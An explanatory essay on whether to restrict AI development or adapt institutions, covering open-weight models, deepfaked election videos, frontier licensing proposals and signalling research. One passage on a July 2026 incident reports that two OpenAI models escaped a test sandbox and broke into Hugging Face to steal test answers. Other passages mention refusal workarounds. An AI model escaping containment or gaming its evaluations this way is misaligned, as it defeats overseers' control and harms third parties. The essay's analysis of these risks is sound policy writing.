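# Regulating AI Development or Adapting Institutions: The Debate over Generative AI and Open-Weight Models

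## Restriction, adaptation and open weights: what the terms mean

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images, sound or video and produces new material of the same kind. Students write essays with it, and forgers use it to make politicians appear to say things they never said. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to limit the harm. One response is to slow or license the development of models, or to control who may have them. The other is to accept the models and change what surrounds them, such as examinations, newsrooms, courtrooms and computer defences. Models that anyone can download complicate the choice, because nobody can take them back after release.

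### Weights and training

A generative model is built around a neural network, which has layers of simple connected units that transform data step by step. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training.

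Developers train a language model by repeatedly giving it a passage and having it predict the next word. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the model's weights, which are its numerical settings, in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers train a video model in a similar way, on clips covered in random noise, until it can recover the picture. Nobody writes down rules of grammar or instructions for how lips move. The model stores such patterns only in its weights, so whoever has the weights has most of what the developer paid for in training.

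This first stage, pre-training, is the most expensive. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples to improve it at a particular job or make it refuse dangerous requests. Many developers add reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

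*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes two downloadable models that generate five-second clips with lip-synchronised speech. For pre-training, the developers prepared 50 million images, 20 million video scenes and 40 million audio tracks, and then 7 million clips with matching sound. Fine-tuning took 4,663 scenes for picture quality and 7,686 for synchronisation. Anyone who downloads such a model can therefore change its behaviour, including training away its refusals, with a tiny fraction of the data used to make it.

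Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Kandinsky developers used it to make a faster version of their own model that produces a clip in ten passes through the network. A company can also distill another company's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from the best existing ones. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a teacher, but it can copy abilities from a model whose weights never left the company's servers.

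### A company's service and one's own machine

A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service its developer controls. Requests go to the company's computers, where the model runs, so the company can block a request, keep a record, ban an account or fix a fault for all users at once. Much of the machinery for this is in the software around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

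An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and modify. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. When people run a model on their own computers, their requests don't reach the developer and the surrounding filters are absent. A website that hosts the file can delete it, which deters casual users, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also can't make anyone install a safer version.

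"One's own machine" covers a wide range of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and Notebookcheck says the model needs a data-centre server such as Nvidia's DGX B200. Most people who want K3 will rent it from a hosting firm, and seven were already offering it through one marketplace when Willison wrote. A host can filter and log requests much as the developer of a closed model does, though a customer who objects can switch to another host. Video models are smaller, and LTX states that its open-weight model LTX-2.5 runs on consumer graphics cards, generates video with matching sound and is suited to fine-tuning.

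Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. Under the Open Source Initiative's formal definition, anyone may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe any data it cannot share, but need not release them.

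Kimi K3 fails this test, although CBS News counted Kimi among the models that are both open-weight and open source. Its licence requires businesses that sell access to models and take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot first. Willison pointed out that Moonshot itself says only "open weight". In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls releasing weights without data or training code "open distribution". The missing data and code matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but little to a forger, who needs only the weights.

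### Where a measure acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws the distinction central to the debate. It describes harm from AI as a chain of steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do damage, a first harm occurs, and wider consequences follow. The paper calls measures that act on development or spread "capability-modifying". Measures that act on later steps are "adaptation", which reduces the harm expected "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability".

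The word "given" means that a measure counts as adaptation if it would still make a difference when the same people have the same model.

Climate policy has the same division, as Bernardi and colleagues observe. Mitigation cuts net carbon dioxide emissions, and adaptation adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway, for example by building sea walls. Adaptation receives 27% of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate they cite, which is less than mitigation receives but still substantial. The comparison is imperfect because forgers and hackers, unlike the sea, look for gaps in defenses, and a tool that finds weaknesses for a defender may also find them for an attacker.

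Restriction means any measure that limits which models developers build or release, or who gets access to them. Most measures in the capability-modifying group are restrictions, but the group also includes changes to a model's behaviour that don't limit access to it, such as training it to mark its outputs as artificial.

A pause in training, such as the six-month one an open letter called for in 2023, is a restriction, and so is a licence that a developer must hold before it may train or release a model. Chip controls restrict development indirectly. Since 2022 the United States has limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, which limits the computing power they can put into a model. Adaptation leaves the models unchanged, as when a university replaces the take-home essay with an oral examination, or a court demands proof of a recording's origin before admitting it as evidence.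 Labelling synthetic media can be either, depending on who does it. A platform that labels a clip after someone uploads it is adapting, while a developer that builds an invisible mark into everything its model produces is changing the model, which is a form of restriction.

A measure can count as adaptation even if the state imposes it. A law that makes it a crime to impersonate a candidate, for example, is adaptation because it deters a use of the model without restricting the model itself. People who prefer adaptation therefore do not necessarily oppose regulation.

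Other measures can serve as both restriction and adaptation. Testing before release is restriction if a failed test stops the release, but it aids adaptation if the developer releases the model anyway after warning the people who maintain vulnerable software. Staged release, in which a company widens access to a model step by step, also does both. Bernardi and colleagues class it as a limit on spread, and later recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt.

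### A forged video of a candidate

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a video on social media imitated the evening news of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI-generated copy of a well-known newsreader announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and a synthetic Connolly then confirmed it. A fake correspondent added that the election was off and that her rival Heather Humphreys would become president by default. The Journal reported that Facebook users viewed the video more than 160,000 times. According to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), it stayed up for almost 12 hours, until Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the account behind it after a call from a newspaper.

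A forger could make such a clip today with a company's video service, or at home with a model like LTX-2.5. The forger's choice determines which measures can have any effect.

| Measure | Acts on | Forger uses a company's service | Forger runs a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause, chip control | Future models | Delays better forgeries only | Delays better forgeries only; the copy on disk keeps working |
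| Ban on releasing weights | Spread of models | No effect, since the model is closed already | Works only if it came before the release |
| Request filter, account ban | Access to the service | Can stop the clip or identify its maker | No effect |
| Developer's watermark | The model's output | Helps platforms recognise the clip | The forger can try to disable or remove it |
| Criminal law on impersonation | The forger's decision | Works if the police can find the forger | The same, but without a company's records to help |
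| Removal or labelling by platforms | Spread of the clip | Works | Works |
| Verifiable origin for genuine broadcasts | What viewers and editors believe | Works where people check | Works where people check |
| Public denial; in the extreme, a new election | Damage already done | Works | Works |

The measures in the last four rows, all of them adaptation, do not depend on the model, so they still apply when it runs on the forger's own computer. That does not mean they work well. Art O'Leary, head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the Connolly video within minutes, and he was satisfied with the response. He also compared the work to "whack-a-mole", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. But the clip stayed online for 12 hours, which suggests that noticing a forgery takes less time than getting it removed.

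Two American cases from 2026 show other limits. In October the platform X took down forged videos about the Democratic Senate candidates Sherrod Brown and James Talarico and suspended the accounts that had posted them. The Associated Press found copies still circulating afterwards, some with hundreds of shares (*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate candidates*, MPR News, 2026). A criminal statute offers little against a suspected Russian network. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged the Brown video a fairly low-tech fake, which limits on the most advanced models would probably not have prevented.

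The other case had a known author, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee. Months earlier it had put out an advertisement in which a computer-made Talarico recited his own old posts, with the words "AI generated" in small type in a corner. No federal rule governed the use of AI in such advertisements, only a patchwork of largely untested state laws, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). A labelling law with a minimum type size could bind a party committee whatever software it used, but it would not bind an anonymous forger.

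Restriction can still be useful. A ban on releasing models with a particular capability spares society the work in the lower half of the table if it comes before any downloadable model has that capability. It is too late for this with convincing video of a politician, because the models are already on people's computers.

### What the two responses compete for

A government can combine restriction with adaptation, for example by licensing the largest training runs while paying for better examinations. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to work on the models, and divide it into avoiding, defending against and remedying harmful use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise adds societal resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt, as a fourth area of research alongside risk assessment, safe development and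 control after deployment.

In practice, restriction and adaptation compete for money and for engineers' time. The UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in total in grants for projects that protect societal systems, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes known spending on resilience as small compared with investment in AI as a whole. An engineer who is testing models for a regulator is also not helping a hospital secure its network. Legal authority is divided, since a national government can forbid a release but in many countries does not set university examinations or decide what a judge admits as evidence.

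Restriction can also sometimes hinder adaptation. A rule that keeps weights from forgers also keeps them from people who would use them to build defences. Dozens of companies made this objection in an open letter in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, disputed it within days. The question is therefore mostly how to divide effort between the two responses. For a given capability, the choice depends on whether the next law or the next million pounds would prevent more harm by holding the model back or by preparing for its arrival. The answer may differ between forged video, which a home computer can already produce, and a capability that only a few companies have.

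## The case for restricting frontier development

People who want to restrict AI mostly worry about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, rather than forged video. These models can do, or may soon do, things such as guide an amateur through making a virus, break into a power grid, or carry out AI research with nobody directing it. Proponents of restriction argue that some of these capabilities could cause irreversible harm. Only a few companies can build models that have them, so it is easiest to intervene at those companies before a model is released, because afterwards millions of people may have it.

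### Why act before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument in detail. Its 24 authors, from universities, think tanks and AI companies, describe three problems that ordinary product rules handle badly.

First, a developer may not know what its model can do. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly, and users find more after release. For example, users discovered that a language model solves problems better when told to reason step by step. Further training or access to a search engine can also add abilities, so a test before release may understate what the model will eventually do.

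Safeguards also let some harmful requests through, because users keep finding wordings that get around a model's refusals and the developer often can't tell whether a request is harmful. For example, the same edit to a photograph may be an artwork or a forgery, depending on whether the person in it agreed.

The last problem is that models can spread beyond their developers' control. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than build one. Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using the outputs of an OpenAI model, though later work found that such copies fall short of the original.

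Any one of these problems would be manageable on its own. For example, a company that finds a hidden ability in a closed model can change its service. But when all three occur together, a company may discover the danger only after copies of the model have left its control.

The claim that few actors can build such models depends mainly on the scarcity of advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI as a matter of national security and compares these chips to enriched uranium. It reports a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can count them, unlike ideas or data. The claim may not hold forever, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that if millions of people could build a frontier model, governments should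 put more effort into regulating its use and protecting against it.

Hendrycks and colleagues would firmly restrict only technologies that help attackers more than defenders and could cause a catastrophe. They want technologies that favour defenders to spread widely, and they call restriction debatable when a technology favours attackers but the harm would stay local. They argue that engineered pathogens justify firm limits because a virus multiplies while scientists are still looking for a cure. Attacks on power and water systems also qualify, because operators often leave software unpatched for years. A forged clip of a candidate would probably fall among the debatable cases.

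### From tests to a ban

The mildest proposal is mandatory testing. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a qualified third party to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks.

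Testing is useful only if developers act on the results, and Anderljung and colleagues sketched four possible outcomes with a response to each. A model with no severe risk needs no extra limits. If the result is unclear, the developer should keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model for perhaps a year. If some uses are dangerous, the developer should add safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If the developer can't control a severe risk, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it. Their worst-case example is an assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture by itself.

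Amodei goes further and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release when a model fails. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to keep unsafe aircraft from flying. The government's power would cover only the four risks he identifies, with protection against political favouritism. Reversal can work for a closed model but not for published weights, so the decision before their release has to be right.

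Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's approval first, whereas under a blocking power it may release its model unless the government objects. Anderljung and colleagues describe a licence to deploy, similar to the approval of a drug, and possibly a second licence to develop. They propose the second because thieves can steal weights before release and companies use new models internally long before customers see them. American law already requires similar approval for experimental aircraft and for people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

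A slowdown goes beyond all of these because it holds back development across the field. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a conditional version, where developers stop when tests find dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should do so. The best-known call for a slowdown, an open letter published in March 2023 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, had no such condition. It asked for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Nobody adopted the moratorium, and as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes, developers have since gone well beyond GPT-4.

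In October 2025, the institute released a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only with broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and with strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. The actor Stephen Fry, quoted in Fortune (2025), argued that people can get the most from AI without pursuing superintelligence. The prohibition would not apply to existing models, but it has no end date, and developers would have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it.

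### Keeping capabilities from terrorists

Not everyone who supports restricting AI development wants to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the very capabilities that would trigger it, and because no state could verify that its rivals had stopped. They rely on the threat of sabotage between great powers, and propose nonproliferation against terrorists and small hostile states. Nonproliferation has three parts and aims to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to more actors.

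Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips are still in the declared building, with the help of cameras that reveal tampering. The chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if smuggled across a border.

Information security protects the weights of the most capable models from theft and from leaks by insiders. AI security covers the safeguards a company uses to detect and refuse malicious requests to its deployed models, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse to supply the sequence of a known pathogen.

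All three would have to hold. A company achieves little by refusing to help a terrorist if he can run its model at home because the weights were stolen or published. Nonproliferation therefore conflicts with open release of any model that could help build a weapon of mass destruction, although it lets companies keep building such models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has criticised nonproliferation because any given capability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year.

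### Misuse and loss of control

These proposals address two dangers. Adaptation works better against one of them, misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. That person usually needs something besides the model, such as DNA from a supplier or a hospital with unpatched software, and society can add defences at each of these points. Anderljung and colleagues, who focus on restriction, also want DNA suppliers to screen orders. Such defences may be late or incomplete, but people know roughly what to build.

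Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. Criminal law does not deter software, and the danger may grow faster than institutions can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Capabilities would then change too fast for anyone to adapt to them. Developers also can't rehearse the late stages without running the risk they want to study.

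Companies and armies may also become dependent on AI gradually, handing over one decision after another until they can no longer function without it. Rules on model releases would do little to prevent this, since each step is an ordinary purchase. Laws that keep people in charge of particular decisions would probably do more, but they are a form of institutional adaptation.

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a power to block releases would not have applied to it. This supports the argument for rules on development. But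 Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Ordinary computer defence worked, at least for a technically expert target and against models pursuing only a good test score.

### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that, because of competition, no company or country will slow down alone. Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technical and institutional means "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

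The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the list that akrolsmir (2026) copied from the site in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. A tally by the commentator thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the signatories at only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, but they include senior figures such as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

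*Pacing the Frontier* asks a government to help build the means of slowing AI development, such as ways to check that every company is keeping to the same limit, in case the world needs them. It does not ask anyone to slow down, whereas the 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training immediately. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan after talking to many of the signatories.

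The distinction let people who disagree about what should happen next sign the same statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while a colleague signed but said he was not in favour of stopping. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that insiders want the option, but not that they would agree on when to use it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy civilisation, welcomed the statement but called it too soft and wanted it to mention an option to stop. Sutskever worried about execution. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* quotes his comment that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

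Amodei soon moved away from the option. By mid-September he had published another essay urging companies to slow frontier development because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording of the July statement. He also said on a podcast that developers may have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", a reason that connects restriction with adaptation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports this remark and his admission that OpenAI had paused its own training because of the Hugging Face breach.

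On this reasoning, restriction gives defenders time to adapt. The value of a slowdown depends on how much they get done during it, and it can end when they are ready. This reasoning suits software flaws, which people can find and repair. It suits loss of control less well, because the extra time would have to go mainly into research on making the models themselves reliable.

### Whether the rules would protect the companies that ask for them

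Some of the companies that would have to obey these rules are asking for them, so critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June essay would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, comparing his plan to letting the makers of new drugs design an approval process so expensive that generic versions never reach the market. Anderljung and colleagues are open to the same suspicion, since several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

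Regulation can favour large companies even when nobody acts in bad faith, because an audit is a smaller burden for a company with billions in revenue than for a new one. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that licensing would create an insurmountable barrier for many new competitors, and *Certified Safe* (2024), which outlines an approval system for frontier models, acknowledges the concern that approval may concentrate development in large organisations. Regulators may also find it hard to resist the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI changes quickly, that companies know more about it than officials do, and that a few firms hold most of the resources.

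Amodei's threshold partly addresses this concern. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model would not have to test that model, and a company that can afford a frontier training run can afford an audit. The threshold is less helpful for a developer who wants to publish weights, because a serious test would have to measure what the model can do after other people have retrained it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest further remedies, such as subsidies for smaller organisations and waiting periods before officials may work for companies they supervised. They concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent.

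Another reply is to have more than one regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one public agency, though it does not claim to have solved the problem and leaves capture out of its formal model. Amodei would accept private evaluators if the government authorises and inspects them. Inspection matters because a lenient evaluator may win the most customers if developers can choose who tests them.

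Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central agency would give every group that AI threatens a single place to lobby. Licensed professionals, for instance, might obtain a rule that one of them must review any AI output that competes with their work. Amodei's limit to four risks is a good defence against this as long as legislators don't add a fifth, since accountants could hardly use a test for help with biological weapons to restrict competition from AI.

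The objection about regulatory capture is therefore strongest against development licences, which determine who may enter the field, and much weaker against testing above a high threshold.

### Acting on harm that has not happened

Critics also object that restriction imposes definite burdens for uncertain benefits. Amodei states this objection more fully than most opponents of regulation do. He writes that officials often lack the knowledge to make complicated trade-offs, and that a law written too early may impose pointless duties while missing the real danger. He had seen this problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work. Anthropic therefore at first supported only laws that require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anderljung and colleagues likewise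 warned in 2023 that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology or burden the safety research they are meant to encourage.

Amodei now replies that the evidence has arrived. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This is strong evidence about cybersecurity, but he is more careful about the other risks. He says biological dangers "may soon follow" and serious danger from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. He proposes mandatory tests in four areas, although the firm evidence is mainly about cybersecurity.

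Requiring tests without proof of harm is defensible, because testing is how a government finds out whether a harm is coming, and its burden is small compared with the damage from a release that goes wrong. A long slowdown or a ban needs stronger evidence because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. Advocates answer that nobody can wait for proof of a catastrophe that would leave no second chance. Soares says experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers would close any bridge with such odds of collapse. But engineers can estimate a bridge's strength from loads, materials and past collapses, while the AI figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened.

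The best evidence that advocates of restriction have concerns cyberattacks, where defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws. The advocates' argument that society can't adapt in time is strongest for loss of control, but the evidence for that risk so far consists of small incidents and forecasts.

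## The case for adapting institutions instead

The case for adaptation usually begins with the ordinary damage that AI models are already doing to schools, employers, newsrooms and courts, while people who favour restriction worry most about catastrophes that have not happened yet.

Many institutions accept things as evidence because they are hard to produce. A teacher takes a good essay as a sign that the student understands the subject. An editor trusts footage of an explosion because faking it used to require a film crew. A judge assumes that a lawyer has looked up the cases cited in a brief. Generative AI can produce all three in minutes, so they no longer prove what they once did, regardless of which company made the model or whether its weights are public.

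### Effort as evidence

Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal is informative when sending it takes less effort for people who have some quality than for people who lack it. Anyone could send the signal, but only people with the quality find it worth the effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. A language model scored how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records showed how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models became widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, which predicted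 whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the job would be completed. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, and little else in their profiles showed their ability, so employers chose those who charged less. The total value of the market fell by only 1%, so the main harm was to the workers who deserved the jobs.

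*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied how employers on the same site responded after April 2023, when the site gave some paying members a button that writes a tailored cover letter. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the button, since employers couldn't tell them from the generated ones. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs on the site, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Overall hiring and wages did not measurably change.

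This adaptation took only months and needed no law or plan. But newcomers may bear much of the harm because they have no past jobs to show. Limits on frontier models would not help them, because a tool from 2023 was already good enough to make the signal unreliable.

People do not always adapt on their own. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that readers still form overly positive impressions of people from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread. Employers who hire often can learn from bad hires, and in the Freelancer data experienced employers reacted more strongly, but someone who receives a single moving apology has no such feedback to learn from.

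Institutions also used to receive less writing because writing took more effort. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI, and reopened later, saying it could separate them from human work. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* (2026) describes similar floods in courts, academic journals and legislatures, and argues that nobody can turn the technology off because capable models run on a laptop. According to the essay, rich people have always been able to hire someone to polish a letter to a politician, and AI gives everyone else the same help. The harm comes from fraud, such as a lobbyist sending hundreds of letters under different citizens' names. A legislature would therefore do better to check that each letter comes from a real constituent than to guess whether a machine wrote it.

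### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan such changes. They sort adaptation by the step it interrupts in their chain from dangerous use to first harm to wider consequences:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, either by denying the attacker something he needs or by a credible threat of punishment.
- Defence assumes that the use happens anyway and makes it less likely to succeed.
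- Remedy assumes that it succeeds and limits the damage that follows.

Election manipulation is one of their worked examples. The dangerous use is making synthetic media to mislead voters, perhaps tailored to each voter. The first harm is that this media gives voters false beliefs about the election. The result may then differ from what voters wanted, or the public may stop trusting elections.

To prevent people from using generative AI to interfere in elections, governments can criminalise such interference, within the limits of free speech, and platforms can require proof that a human is opening an account, which makes networks of fake accounts more expensive. Defences include public awareness campaigns, provenance records that track a photograph from the camera through each edit, and detection tools that help platforms label or remove forgeries. If interference still occurs, the remedies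 are an impartial public investigation and, in extreme cases, a new vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections.

Some of these measures can work against each other. A campaign that teaches voters to distrust video also helps politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Institutions therefore have to check whether a measure works. Bernardi and colleagues propose a three-step cycle in which society identifies and assesses risks, finds and compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures their effect.

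An election commission could begin with developers' test results, data on how people use the models, and reports of earlier incidents. It would then compare possible measures by cost and effect on legitimate speech. Strict identity checks, for instance, might stop some fake accounts but also silence dissidents who need anonymity. After the campaign, the commission would measure the results. In Ireland, the forged Connolly broadcast was removed slowly, which suggests that the next round of work should go into faster takedowns rather than more monitoring.

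Adaptation of this kind doesn't remove useful capabilities from models. Removing a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists who fight disease. The cycle's weakness is that it can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. Some of these problems may also be hard to reverse, such as unrest after sudden mass unemployment.

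### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that adaptation should usually come before restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform society but expect this to take decades, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. Factories didn't benefit much from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. If AI spreads as slowly, institutions have time to adjust.

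The argument about misuse does not depend on slow adoption. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, because only the attacker's own software connects the email to a stolen password. If developers make the model refuse such requests, they block honest users, and if they don't, it helps criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training act where the attack is visible, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

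Nonproliferation has what Narayanan and Kapoor call a single point of failure. If a country relies on keeping a model away from attackers, one theft or one cheaper training method can defeat the policy, and the country may have neglected its other defences. With fewer developers, more products would also depend on the same model and share its flaws. Computer worms spread in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

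In May 2026 they wrote a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's suggestion that AI might justify extraordinary government action. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate but no one has demonstrated. It puts the burden on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. They argue that a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these marks it has.

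Voluntary testing before release ranks low on this scale, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. They also call export controls on chips modest, though not very effective at preventing capabilities from becoming widely available. Amodei wants a power to block releases, which would have the first two marks but, if Congress enacted it, not the third. An emergency order against publishing model weights would have all three.

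They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, yet nonproliferation has still taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. The methods for building AI are widely known, and rival states can match leading models within months. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck. That is a good answer for training the next frontier model, but not for one that already exists, because copying a model's files doesn't require advanced chips.

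To keep restrictions working, a government would therefore have to extend them from chips to published weights, then to companies' services, and perhaps to research and the movement of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge their opponents to say where they would stop. Amodei has partly answered by limiting his proposal to four risks.

The essay supports this warning with two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. In the second case, the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch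 later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

The encryption case is good evidence that governments can misjudge a technology, but encryption mainly protects the people who use it. The case is therefore more relevant to tools that find software flaws, which defenders also need, than to a model that could design a biological virus. American law requires approval to hold certain dangerous germs, and few people think that is a mistake.

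### Better institutions or only safer ones

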